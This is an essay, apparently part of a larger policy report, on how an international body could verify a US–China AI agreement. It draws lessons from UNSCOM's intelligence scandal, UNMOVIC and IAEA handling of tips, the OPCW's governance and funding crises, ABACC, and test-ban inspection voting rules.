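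When the antenna story appeared on 2 March, the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny it. A State Department spokesman said only that Iraq was a unique case and need not be a precedent for other inspections. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi agents regularly took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. Butler privately said that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

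The evidence for the scanners is stronger than for the antennas, because the American government confirmed the scanners, while the antenna story rests on unnamed officials and on documents that the Post described. Blix later told the Iraq Inquiry that some UNSCOM inspectors had certainly come from intelligence services and worked for both employers, though he did not know how often.

### How UNSCOM ended

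UNSCOM was in serious trouble before the newspapers published anything. Iraq had stopped UNSCOM's inspections in August 1998 and its monitoring in October. UNSCOM's staff left Iraq in December, just before American and British aircraft bombed the country, and never returned. Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions, while the United States and Britain did not.

The reports made it much harder for the inspectors to return. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the reports alleged that information from UNSCOM had helped Washington choose targets for the December bombing. Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and its supporters could now cite American officials. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification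 and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* attributes this decision to allegations that UNSCOM had been biased and that Western agencies had used it to spy. Iraq had driven the inspectors out before the scandal, but the scandal probably explains why the Council did not send UNSCOM back.

### UNMOVIC's rules

A panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim reviewed the inspections for the Security Council. In *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels Established*, it recommended judging any information strictly by its credibility and its relevance to the mandate. It also said that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors. The panel wanted monitoring equipment to have written specifications and be bought independently, which would make it harder for a government assisting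 the inspectors to add an antenna for its own spying.

UNMOVIC adopted much of this in the plan that its first chairman, Blix, submitted to the Council as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2000). Most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Only Blix and one office would receive intelligence. The head of that office would assess each tip and share it only with people Blix named. The office could ask suppliers to clarify their tips and tell them what kinds of information would be useful. Blix also moved the inspectors' transit point from the American base in Bahrain to Cyprus and bought commercial satellite images.

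### Did the reforms work?

The new rules did not persuade Iraq to admit the inspectors. Iraq rejected the resolution that created UNMOVIC because it offered no certain end to sanctions, and agreed to inspections only in September 2002. Blix thought Iraq agreed mainly because of the American military build-up.

UNMOVIC's inspections ran from 27 November 2002 to 18 March 2003. Iraq never refused its inspectors access, though it had often refused UNSCOM's, and by mid-February Blix had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where inspectors were going. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the reforms. Iraq was facing an invasion and, as it turned out, had no stockpiles to hide. Blix had also told his inspectors not to humiliate their hosts. Even so, Iraqi officials occasionally called the inspectors spies.

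Member states supplied increasing amounts of intelligence during the winter. Britain alone used about 30 pieces of intelligence to suggest 19 sites, according to the Iraq Inquiry. UNMOVIC visited seven of them, partly examined another and searched one more with ground-penetrating radar. But in about 700 inspections, tips from all governments led to only three finds, none of them weapons of mass destruction. The IAEA's magazine lists them as a cache of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads. Blix told the BBC that this shook him because he had been promised the best intelligence available, according to The Independent.

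A search that finds nothing is still informative. If nine in ten of an agency's tips are good, as it claims, the chance of ten failures in a row is one in ten billion, assuming that the tips are independent and that inspectors recognise what they find. UNMOVIC's record was less clear-cut, because Iraq might have moved things before a visit, but it should still have made governments less confident in their remaining tips.

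Blix was also able to publicly contradict the United States, his most powerful supplier of intelligence. On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite images of trucks at a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was cleaning up before inspections. Blix replied that the two images were taken several weeks apart and might show routine work. He told the Council that inspectors could base their reports only on evidence they could examine themselves and present publicly.

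UNMOVIC was less strict about keeping intelligence flowing only from governments to inspectors than its rules suggest. Blix told the Iraq Inquiry that UNMOVIC had probably let suppliers know whether a tip had led to anything. He said a rigid chairman would have made them wait for his report to the Council, but he thought some flexibility was reasonable. Governments are more willing to give a second tip when they have heard what happened to the first. But the supplier also learns something about the inspected state before other governments do, and nobody outside the inspectorate and the supplier government can check that the inspectors shared nothing more.

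On balance, the reforms did what their designers could reasonably expect. No operation like the hidden antennas has come to light at UNMOVIC, and governments still shared intelligence under the stricter rules. Blix concluded in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that an inspectorate could work with intelligence agencies while remaining independent. But even independent inspectors could not control how governments used their own intelligence. UNMOVIC withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003, and the war began the next day.

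### How the IAEA tests what it receives

Blix had brought many of these habits from the IAEA. According to the US government's International Information Programs, he said the agency wanted intelligence from several sources because some of what it received was disinformation. It also had to keep the material secure, or governments would not share their best information.

The agency's best-known success with this method came in early 2003. The United States gave it documents about an alleged agreement by Niger to sell uranium to Iraq. The IAEA compared their format, contents and signatures with genuine letters from Niger's government and raised the matter with Iraq. On 7 March its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, as VOA reported. Four days later CIA's *Iraq* (2003), a secret note, accepted his conclusion. According to the note, Washington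 had warned the IAEA of its doubts about the documents, which came from another government.

ElBaradei said that "a number of states" had supplied such material. Several governments may pass the same forgery to each other, so an inspectorate has to ask where each got its information before treating their reports as independent.

The IAEA's practice is less fair to an accused state when the supplier insists on secrecy. In 2008 the agency questioned Iran about documents that suggested research on a nuclear warhead, but it could not give Iran copies of some of them. Iran called the material forged. It might have said so anyway, but it could not check the originals for signs of forgery the way the IAEA had checked the Niger papers.

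### The test ban compromise

The negotiators of the nuclear test ban treaty faced the same issue in the 1990s. The United States wanted to request inspections based on data from its own satellites and sensors. China argued that only data from the shared monitoring network should justify a request, because national capabilities were so unequal that a few states would otherwise decide whom to accuse.

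Under the compromise, a state may use technical information from its own satellites and sensors to request an on-site inspection, if it collected the information in line with international law. The request must include all the data it is based on, and the accused state receives it within hours. A council of member governments then decides whether to inspect. The United States could therefore use its better sensors, but other governments would see its evidence before any inspection.

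China and Iran remained uneasy. When China signed the treaty in 1996, it declared that it opposed any use of espionage or human informants that abused the right to verify. Iran said national technical means should only supplement the shared network and should be phased out as the network improved. Nobody knows how well the compromise would work, because the treaty has not entered into force.

| | IAEA | Test ban treaty |
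|---|---|---|
| What governments may supply | Any relevant information, including from informants | Technical information that they collected lawfully |
| Who receives it | The inspectorate, in confidence | The council and the accused state |
| What the accused state sees | What the supplier permits | The request and its data |
| Main weakness | The accused may be unable to test the evidence | A state that wants to protect its sources may stay silent |

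An AI agreement could use both rules, the IAEA's for deciding where to look and the test ban treaty's for formal accusations.

### A procedure for tips

The cases above suggest the following procedure for confidential tips:

1. A single office receives every tip. It logs the supplier, the date, how the supplier says it got the information, and whether any other government passed it on.
2. The office rejects tips that have nothing to do with the agreement.
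3. Analysts look for evidence that the supplier neither collected nor processed. Without it, the body does not inspect.
4. The body chooses the time of any inspection and does not tell the supplier. Inspectors carry only equipment that the body has bought and checked.
5. The accused state sees the body's own evidence and has 48 hours to answer. If it could destroy crucial evidence in that time, inspectors arrive first and ask at the gate.
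6. Any finding rests on evidence that the body can show to the accused state.
7. The supplier hears the result when every other party does. The office may ask it to clarify a tip, and logs each question.

If UNSCOM had chosen its own inspection dates, the governments supplying it with intelligence would have found it harder to prepare to eavesdrop during an inspection. Logging the original source of each tip helps prevent a verification body from treating several reports based on the same documents, such as the forged Niger papers, as independent confirmation. The log also lets auditors from uninvolved states see whether a government sends tips only about its rivals. The body cannot force that government to report its friends, so it also needs to search every party's territory at random.

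Some suppliers will share less if they hear nothing back. A shared log also makes a leak more damaging, so the office should keep suppliers' names separate from the tips and limit who can match the two.

### A tip about a hidden data centre

In a hypothetical case, an agreement requires every large data centre to be declared. The United States tells the verification body that a building in Inner Mongolia, registered as a cold store, is an undeclared data centre. A secret American AI system has given the building a score of 0.96, based on satellite images and intercepted messages. The United States supplies the coordinates and the score, but not the images, messages or software.

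A week later Britain reports the same building. The office asks Britain for its source, learns that it is repeating the American analysis, and logs one source instead of two. If the software has the same error rates as in the earlier example, where one alert in twelve was real, the chance that this building is a data centre is about 8%. Wrongly counting the British report as a second, independent alert would raise that to 89%. Even the 8% is a guess, because nobody outside the American government has tested the software.

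The body then orders its own images of fifty buildings in the region, because a request for this one alone could warn China through a satellite company. Infrared images show that the cold store gives off a lot of heat, and other images show a large new substation. If 80% of hidden data centres but only 10% of cold stores would look this hot, the chance that it is a hidden data centre rises from 8% to 42%. If 70% of hidden data centres but only 5% of cold stores would have such a substation, the chance rises to 91%. That is probably too high, because a big freezing plant would explain both the heat and the substation.

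The body now has enough evidence of its own to approach China. It shows the Chinese government the images, says that outside information prompted the search, and asks for an explanation within 48 hours. The body can accept this delay because removing thousands of chips would take many trucks, and it can order more images in the meantime. Blix made a similar point about Iraq, where a few hours' warning was enough to hide documents but not to dismantle a missile programme. Computer records can disappear even faster, so if the body suspected a forbidden training run at a declared site, it would have to send inspectors before asking for an explanation.

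China might reply with photographs of freezers and an invitation to visit. The inspectors would count any AI chips they found, without recording what else was in the building. If the building was a cold store, the body would close the case and log a failure for the American system. If it was a data centre, the body would cite its own images, China's answer and the chip count in its finding, but not the American score.

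The United States would learn from either result whether its software had been right. A government could therefore also misuse the procedure by submitting hundreds of doubtful buildings and training its AI on the inspectors' answers, while its rival put up with the visits. The body can prevent most of this by inspecting only where its own evidence supports a tip. If the images of the cold store had shown nothing unusual, the United States would have received no answer. It could still have made a formal accusation, but would have had to show China the images and messages behind the score.

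## Sharing control of seats, staff and money

UNSCOM answered to the whole Security Council, but member states lent it most of its staff and decoded its recordings, and one of them used the commission for its own spying. Whoever staffs and funds a verification body can gain more control over it than its mandate suggests. The founding governments should settle staffing and funding in the treaty, because a government that has gained control is unlikely to vote to give it up.

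### Whether to have a body at all

The United States and China could also inspect each other without a verification body. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classifies 99 inspection mechanisms from 31 arms control agreements by who does the inspecting. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspect each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms (95%). In agreements with more members, the parties inspect each other under 53% of the mechanisms, a body created by the treaty inspects under 26%, and an existing outside body inspects under 21%.

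Verification bodies run only 21% of all mechanisms in the data, but they carry out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, which take place when one state challenges another's compliance. They also tend to have access to wider areas, while parties inspecting each other look more closely at particular items. Chennery and colleagues conclude that an institution's credibility matters most between adversaries. They recommend starting with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and preparing an international inspectorate for later.

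The study came out of the same Uppsala research sprint in April 2026 as the verification scores, and its sample is small. Even if the 13 challenge mechanisms were a random sample, the true share run by bodies could be anywhere from about 39% to 91%. They are not a random sample, because each agreement contributes about three mechanisms on average and negotiators copy earlier treaties. The data also show what negotiators chose, which may differ from what worked. Two superpowers with equal inspectorates had little need for a third party, so the 95% figure is weak evidence of what China should want from an agreement in which the other side has most of the chips and better software.

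### Open membership or a club

Any state can join the OPCW by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. The IAEA, with more than 180 members, is almost as open. Both therefore include countries that distrust each other, which a body must do to check rivals.

Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several overlapping institutions to govern AI, some open to all countries and others restricted to those that share values or have the relevant technology. They think small coalitions can move faster, but warn that states unhappy with one institution may set up a competing one. They therefore considered Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI summit prudent.

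A club of allies is poorly suited to verification. Its members have little need to inspect each other's data centres, and a rival outside the club has no reason to admit the club's inspectors or believe their reports. A club can still develop and test equipment that an open body later uses, provided that outsiders can examine the designs.

### Seats on the board

Nearly two hundred governments cannot supervise inspectors from week to week, so they elect a smaller board. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the IAEA allocates board seats by both technical capability and geography. Countries with advanced nuclear technology hold 13 of the 35 seats, and the IAEA's full membership fills the other 22 through elections for two-year terms, with a balance between regions. The Chemical Weapons Convention divides the 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive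 Council among regions and reserves some of each region's seats for countries with large chemical industries.

Russia has lost its seat on that council, and in November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win one back, getting 46 votes and losing to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026). Its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that a bloc of states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats, according to Telyashev's report for Russian state media, *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом* (2026).

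Any 14 members, about a third of the council, can block a decision of substance, because such decisions need two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. Russia's defeat changed the count by only one seat. Western countries have ten seats and Eastern Europe five, so allies could already reach 14 when Russia held one of the Eastern European seats. Russia was also allowed to stand for election, and members may reasonably prefer another candidate when several governments accuse Russian troops of using banned chemicals in Ukraine. But the result still leaves Russia, which has a large chemical industry, under inspection and without a vote on the council that oversees the inspectors. This gives it one more reason to reject their findings.

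An AI body could limit the size of blocs directly. Suppose its board has 15 seats, five for the countries with the most AI computing power and ten for countries that the members elect by region. If a decision needs ten votes, six members can block it, so the treaty could limit each military alliance to five seats. States would argue about what counts as an alliance, and some would coordinate without a formal one, but the rule would stop America's allies from taking all five technology seats and half the elected ones.

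### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's members appoint its head for four years, on the council's recommendation, and may renew the appointment once. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no rule for dismissing the head, as its members discovered in 2002. The IAEA's board chooses its head by a two-thirds majority, and the full membership must approve the choice.

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, had led the OPCW since it opened in 1997. In May 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second term, lasting until 2005. He then tried to persuade Iraq to join the convention, which would have brought OPCW inspectors into the country.

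In early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani removed. It accused him of mismanaging money, demoralising the staff and seeking roles for the organisation that its members had not approved. Bustani blamed the financial trouble on members that paid late or too little. He believed the United States really wanted him gone because inspections in Iraq might have weakened its case for war. Washington also asked Brazil to recall him, although the head of the OPCW does not work for his own government.

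Bustani refused to resign. In March an American motion of no confidence got 17 votes in the Executive Council, 11 fewer than it needed. The United States then called a special session of all the members, where a motion needed two-thirds of the votes for and against, and abstentions didn't count. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani, seven voted against and 43 abstained.

The 48 states that voted to dismiss Bustani were about a third of the membership and just under half of the 98 that voted or abstained, but they cast 87% of the votes counted, because abstentions were excluded. The United States paid 22% of the budget, and many members feared that it would stop paying if Bustani stayed. Abstaining let a government avoid both endorsing the dismissal and risking the loss of US funding.

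Bustani took the case to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled his dismissal unlawful. The judges held that member governments could not end an appointment at their unlimited discretion, because the independence of international officials protects the organisation as well as the official. They awarded him his lost pay up to 2005 and €50,000 in moral damages. By then Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina was head of the OPCW, and the invasion of Iraq was over.

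Historians may never settle how much Iraq had to do with the dismissal. Even on the American account, a large contributor removed the head of a verification body on charges that no judge had examined, and the remedy came fifteen months later, too late to protect the office. An AI treaty could list the grounds for dismissal, require a vote of two-thirds of all members, and have judges confirm the grounds before the head leaves. With about 145 members in 2002, dismissal under that rule would have needed 97 votes.

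The United States was less successful at the IAEA. It opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, who had exposed the forged Niger documents, but could not win enough support on the board and dropped its opposition in 2005. A single non-renewable term of six or seven years would avoid such contests and give the head less reason to please the governments that vote.

### Hiring inspectors and refusing them

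The IAEA and the OPCW mostly hire their own staff on contracts and forbid them to take instructions from governments. The IAEA also uses experts paid by governments, which gives it skills it cannot afford and those governments a say in which skills it gets. OPCW staff normally have to leave after seven years. This keeps any one group from becoming entrenched, but inspectors who will soon need a job at home may hesitate to offend a government that could employ them.

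Neither the OPCW nor the IAEA gives each country a fixed number of posts. Both must put competence and integrity first and then recruit from as many regions as possible. In its budget for 2026 and 2027, the OPCW (2025) again urges its head to consider geographical and gender balance, following a 2023 action plan on geographical representation. Under the IAEA's statute, recruiters should also take members' financial contributions into account, which favours the countries that already have the most influence.

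Individual appointments can also cause disputes. In November 2026, according to UNN, Ukraine demanded that the IAEA cancel the appointment of a Russian official who was under sanctions. Refusing to hire any Russians would hardly be neutral, but a verification body could keep officials off cases that involve their own country or a country at war with theirs.

An inspected state usually has some right to refuse inspectors. The IAEA needs a state's consent before it assigns an inspector there, and can take repeated refusals to its board. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several experienced inspectors, about a third of the core team in the country, according to IAEA head Rafael Grossi. The safeguards agreement allowed this, but it removed inspectors who knew Iran's enrichment plants well. The OPCW's rule is harder to abuse. The OPCW sends every member a list of inspectors, and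 each member has 30 days to object to anyone on it. A member may also object later, but it cannot block an inspector from an inspection that the OPCW has already announced.

Refusing inspectors would do more damage in AI because few people have the necessary skills. Suppose a body has 120 inspectors, 30 of whom can examine an AI chip's internal software, and 20 of those 30 come from the United States and its allies. If China may refuse anyone, it can reject those 20 and leave ten specialists. If it may refuse only a tenth of the list, or 12 inspectors, without giving reasons, at least 18 specialists remain. The body would also have to train specialists from countries allied with neither rival, or every sensitive visit would depend on experts from one side or the other.

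### Who pays

OPCW members pay according to the United Nations scale, which is based mainly on national income. OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) divides about €80 million among the 193 members.

| Member | Share | Amount due for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | €17.6 million |
| China | 20.2% | €16.2 million |
| Japan | 7.0% | €5.6 million |
| Germany | 5.8% | €4.6 million |
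| United Kingdom | 4.0% | €3.2 million |
| Russia | 2.1% | €1.7 million |
| Smallest members | 0.001% | €800 each |

The United States must pay 22,000 times as much as Tuvalu, but each has one vote when all the members meet. The United States can also exert influence by delaying its payment.

*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW's new head, the Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, told members on 23 November 2026 that a quarter of the year's budget was missing. She had written to staff that the largest payer had not yet paid in full. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026) reports that about €20 million in dues was missing and that she had ordered a pause in operations from 1 December. The United States owed €17.6 million for the whole year, so other countries must have owed at least €2.4 million.

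The OPCW had little money in reserve. Its fund for late payments has a target of €8 million to €9 million, enough for five or six weeks of spending, and its members had noted a year earlier that 32 states were in arrears. Its work in Syria was especially vulnerable because it depends mainly on voluntary contributions, and Koblentz (2026) reports in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Inspectors in Syria were making progress with the new government on the remains of the old programme. Nothing in these reports suggests that Washington was punishing the OPCW for a finding, but a government that wanted to do so could withhold money in the same way.

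The IAEA has similar difficulties. The United States and China are responsible for roughly $250 million, or 45%, of its annual budget, and both increasingly pay late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* (Carlson and Tilemann, 2026). Grossi said in June 2026 that without significant payments the agency would soon be unable to meet its legal obligations. About €124 million of the 2025 dues, nearly a third, was still unpaid when the EU commented on that year's accounts (EEAS, *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*).

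The Japan Times (2023) had already reported a shortfall of about €220 million in the agency's €650 million budget, with the same two countries owing the most. Smaller members pay late as well. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* quotes Grossi as saying that 44% of members were in arrears, though a few large debts cause most of the shortfall.

Voluntary contributions fill some of the gap. Some governments insist on a small regular budget and then pay extra for the programmes they consider vital. Carlson and Tilemann warn in a column for APLN, an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear policy, that this can dilute the agency's neutrality and give donors disproportionate influence. Inspectors may apply the same rules everywhere but still inspect some countries more thoroughly because a donor paid for it.

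If a fee on every AI chip funded an AI body, those with the most to inspect would pay the most, but the United States would pay about 72% of the budget, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its share of computing power. Capping each state's share would work better. If no state paid more than 10%, a reserve worth a fifth of the annual budget would cover a year without the two largest payers. On the OPCW's scale of contributions, the same protection would require a reserve of 42%. Other members would have to pay more under a cap, but they may think this is fair if it means not depending on Washington or Beijing. Voluntary contributions could go into a common fund, where donors could not choose which countries or sites their money is spent on.

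### Signs of trouble

Outsiders rarely see a government give a verification body an order. They are more likely to notice changes in how it works.

| | Signs of capture | Signs of paralysis |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Only one alliance and its friends join | Members with large sites leave, and nobody replaces the lost access |
| Board | The same alliance wins every close vote | Decisions repeatedly fall just short of the required majority |
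| Head | Governments turn on a head who contradicted them | The post stays vacant because no candidate has enough votes |
| Staff | One country's nationals run the offices that choose sites and assess tips | Refusals leave too few specialists to make planned visits |
| Money | Donors decide which countries get the most attention | Late dues stop routine inspections |

Any of these can have an innocent explanation, so an auditor should look at several years of records. Random visits, like those that test a software ranking, can also show whether donors have been steering the inspectors.

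### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil found a way to share control equally. Both ran secret uranium enrichment programmes under military governments, and both stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the 1990s. Each worried that the other might build a bomb. After civilian governments took over, Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney visited each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. In July 1991 their successors agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in Rio de Janeiro.

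Argentina and Brazil each appoint two of the four members of ABACC's governing commission. An Argentine and a Brazilian alternate each year as its chief executive and deputy. The two countries share the costs equally. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants. Most of them work for their own country's nuclear authorities but answer to ABACC during the inspections it calls them in for.

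Inspectors on loan from governments were one of UNSCOM's weaknesses. They cause fewer problems at ABACC because Argentina and Brazil each send experts to inspect the other's plants on the same terms. Both countries also learn the inspection methods by using them, so neither has to rely on the other's account of how they work.

Two partners can also agree to overlook each other's violations. To reassure other countries, Argentina, Brazil, ABACC and the IAEA signed an agreement in December 1991 under which the IAEA also inspects the plants and reaches its own conclusions. The two agencies coordinate to avoid duplicating work. The IAEA's involvement has caused friction with Brazil, which in 2004 put screens around its centrifuges at Resende to hide the design. The IAEA accepted a compromise that let inspectors see enough of the surrounding equipment to track the uranium.

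ABACC has outlasted several economic crises and changes of government, but much of its success is due to conditions that preceded it. The two countries were already fairly equal when they agreed to equal votes on the commission, since their nuclear programmes were of broadly similar size and neither had built a weapon. Both governments also wanted to end an expensive rivalry.

### AI bodies, existing and proposed

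The literature review *International AI Institutions* covers 49 proposals for new AI institutions, some of which would only collect scientific evidence while others would enforce limits. The review leaves open whether such bodies should decide by consensus or majority, and whether an informal club would be enough at first. Wasil and colleagues describe one common proposal, a body that would certify national regulators. It would need few inspectors of its own, but China would have to trust American officials to inspect American companies.

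Daley's joint technical body for the United States and China would be closer to ABACC. The two governments could each appoint half of its commission, alternate the top post and send inspectors to each other's data centres. Chinese inspectors would be much busier than American ones, since most of the sites would be American. An evenly split commission could also deadlock. ABACC's founders could accept that risk because the IAEA would keep inspecting, but no such agency exists for AI. The United States and China could instead agree in advance on experts from other countries to decide when the commission cannot.

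The network of national AI institutes has useful skills but the wrong membership for this job. Its members test AI models together and compare methods. Nine countries and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. The founders included the American and British institutes but no Chinese one, so China would have little reason to accept the network's findings, however competent the tests.

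The UN's scientific panel on AI has much broader membership. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the first members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel cannot demand records from anyone. *International AI Institutions* cites critics who expect such panels to have trouble getting data from companies, a problem that climate scientists have faced much less. Most of those companies are based in the United States, so its opposition could make the data harder to get.

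The United States has put more effort into Pax Silica, an initiative that brings friendly countries together to secure the supply of chips and other AI technology. In November 2026 the United States and nine other participants signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and infrastructure, according to Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, counts eight partners and says the effort concerns risks involving China. Science and Technology Daily, which belongs to China's science ministry, presents the declaration as a political obstacle to cooperation.

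Chinese diplomats had already made the same objection. When asked in August about reports that Washington would bar members of one of its AI partnerships from belonging to rival initiatives, a foreign ministry spokesman said that countries had the right to choose their partners (Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026)). When asked in September about an American-backed trial in Panama of a system that verifies the origin and ownership of AI cargo, another spokesman called for open and inclusive development of AI (Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026)).

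China has its own interest in making this objection, since in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai and would like other countries to join. The objection is still sound for verification. If the Panama system became the accepted way to check where chips go, China would be subject to its results but have no part in running it. Exclusive groupings also make countries choose a camp, which leaves fewer uninvolved states. A later agreement would need those states to supply judges, software custodians and inspectors whom both sides accept.

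### Equal votes and unequal technology

A general agreement on AI would have many members, but few would have much to inspect. Suppose 42 countries join and each has one vote. A two-thirds majority is 28, so countries with no large data centres could set the budget and choose the head even if the United States and China both objected. Those two would probably refuse to join on such terms, or would join and pay their contributions late.

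Weighting votes by computing power would be worse. The United States, with about 72% of it, would have a two-thirds majority by itself, and China, with 10%, could not block anything. Other members would have no reason to regard the body as theirs.

Requiring both a two-thirds majority and the consent of the United States and China would protect each from the other. It would also let either stop the body from working by refusing to agree on a budget or a new head. The treaty can make such a veto less useful by saying what happens when members disagree:

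- If they cannot agree on a budget, last year's continues, with an adjustment for inflation.
- If they cannot agree on a new head, a deputy from a third country takes over until they do.
- If a state falls a year behind with its dues, it loses its veto on money and appointments but keeps its right to the data.

The two powers could keep an unlimited veto over changes to the agreement's limits, such as the maximum size of a training run. They are unlikely to give up control over such changes, and a veto would leave the existing limits and inspections in place.

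These rules would give small countries real influence over a technology that most of them don't have. This is defensible because they would live with the consequences of a violation and have less reason than either rival to hide one. But they may sell their votes or follow a powerful ally, as the abstentions in Bustani's case suggest. They make the body harder to capture only if they can risk voting against the largest contributor, so the cap on contributions matters as much as the voting rule.

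The United States might decide that even this gives others too much control. It cast one of the two votes against the UN panel, and its late dues have helped stop work at the OPCW. It could leave under any voting rule, and the body would then have far less to inspect.

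## Turning evidence into findings

In the earlier example of the cold store in Inner Mongolia, the chance of a hidden data centre was about 91%, based on the verification body's own images. That may be enough to send inspectors but not enough to accuse China in public. Governments have to choose both thresholds, since they can't be determined by measurement, and they will be tempted to set them differently for allies and rivals.

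### How much verification is enough

Nancy Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, studied choices of this kind in the debate over nuclear test bans. Daley concludes from her work that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Technical evidence narrows the argument, because instruments have known limits, evasion costs money, and testers can measure false alarms. But governments decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate.

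The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year illustrates this. When the Soviet Union offered three, as it had between 1959 and 1961, the United States first replied that it needed 10 to 12. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, it came down to 10 a few weeks later and then to seven. Seismology is very unlikely to have improved enough in a few weeks to explain the change. The US State Department's summary of its official history, *Summary of Print Volume VII*, records that even members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about the number.

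Suppose seismologists could not identify 50 tremors a year on Soviet territory, and five of those tremors were secret tests. Inspectors who picked three tremors at random would have a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site. With seven visits, the chance would be 55%. A government might accept 28% if it thought five small tests would make little military difference, but reject even 55% if it feared they could lead to a new type of warhead. The Soviet government also had an objection to inspections that Washington did not share. According to SIPRI, it held that inspection without disarmament amounted to espionage, so it would have seen four more visits as four more chances to spy.

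Opponents of an agreement can exploit this. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article on later test ban negotiations, accuses the ban's opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and calling them a fatal flaw. It concludes that adequate verification was feasible, so the main obstacle was political. Supporters can also play down uncertainty. A government that honestly finds 55% too low is not misusing science.

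Honest doubts are easier to tell from obstruction if the parties agree on a standard before anyone has a case to defend. For AI, Daley would have them settle how large an undeclared training run the regime must detect, how quickly and with what probability, and how to count a run that several companies share. For example, they might require an 80% chance of detecting a run of twice the permitted size within 30 days. A critic would then have to show that the system fails to meet that standard, which is harder than imagining one more way to cheat. Daley also wants both sides to agree on the threats used in the tests, testers to disclose who paid for them, and independent teams to be able to repeat them. The parties would have to revisit the standard regularly, because better training methods may let a permitted run produce the kind of model they wanted to prevent.

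### Who can start an inspection

Under the test ban treaty, an inspection needs approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council, so 22 members can block it by voting against it or abstaining.

The Chemical Weapons Convention instead puts the burden on members who want to stop an inspection. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council (31 members) vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Eleven members can therefore ensure that an inspection proceeds by not voting to stop it.

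In June 2025, 19 of the IAEA board's 35 members voted to find Iran in non-compliance and three voted against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The others abstained or did not vote. If the test ban council split in the same proportions over an inspection, about 28 members would support it, two fewer than needed to approve it. On the chemical weapons council, the same split would let an inspection go ahead, because only three or four members would vote to stop it, far short of the 31 required.

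The test ban treaty becomes less cautious once an inspection has begun. The articles published by CTBTO give these rules for later decisions:

| Decision | Votes needed on the 51-member council |
|---|---|
| Continue after the team's progress report, due within 25 days | None, unless 26 vote to stop |
| Drill for samples | 26 in favour |
| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 in favour |
| End it early, if the team recommends this | None, unless 34 vote to continue |

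A group of 22 that could have prevented the inspection can't end it. If a state abuses its right to request inspections, the council can also suspend that right or the state's eligibility for a council seat.

These two treaties guard against different mistakes. The test ban's negotiators worried that inspections could be a cover for spying, and an underground explosion leaves traces for weeks, so a few days of debate would do little harm. Chemical weapons are easier to move, so a delay could give a country time to remove the evidence. An AI agreement resembles the chemical weapons treaty when the evidence is computer records, and the test ban when the evidence is a large building full of chips.

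### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection, although the voting rule makes one almost impossible to block. The accusing state has to name a country and a place, and may have to reveal how it got its information. If the inspectors find nothing, the accusing state has embarrassed itself and perhaps cleared a guilty state. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return.

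The inspection rules make failure more likely. A host may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site, and it may cover equipment unrelated to the accusation. Suppose a government values exposing a violation at 10 and rates the harm of a failed inspection at 20. It should request an inspection only if the chance of success is above two-thirds. If the host can hide the evidence half the time, even a government that is certain of the violation has only a 50% chance of success, so it won't request one.

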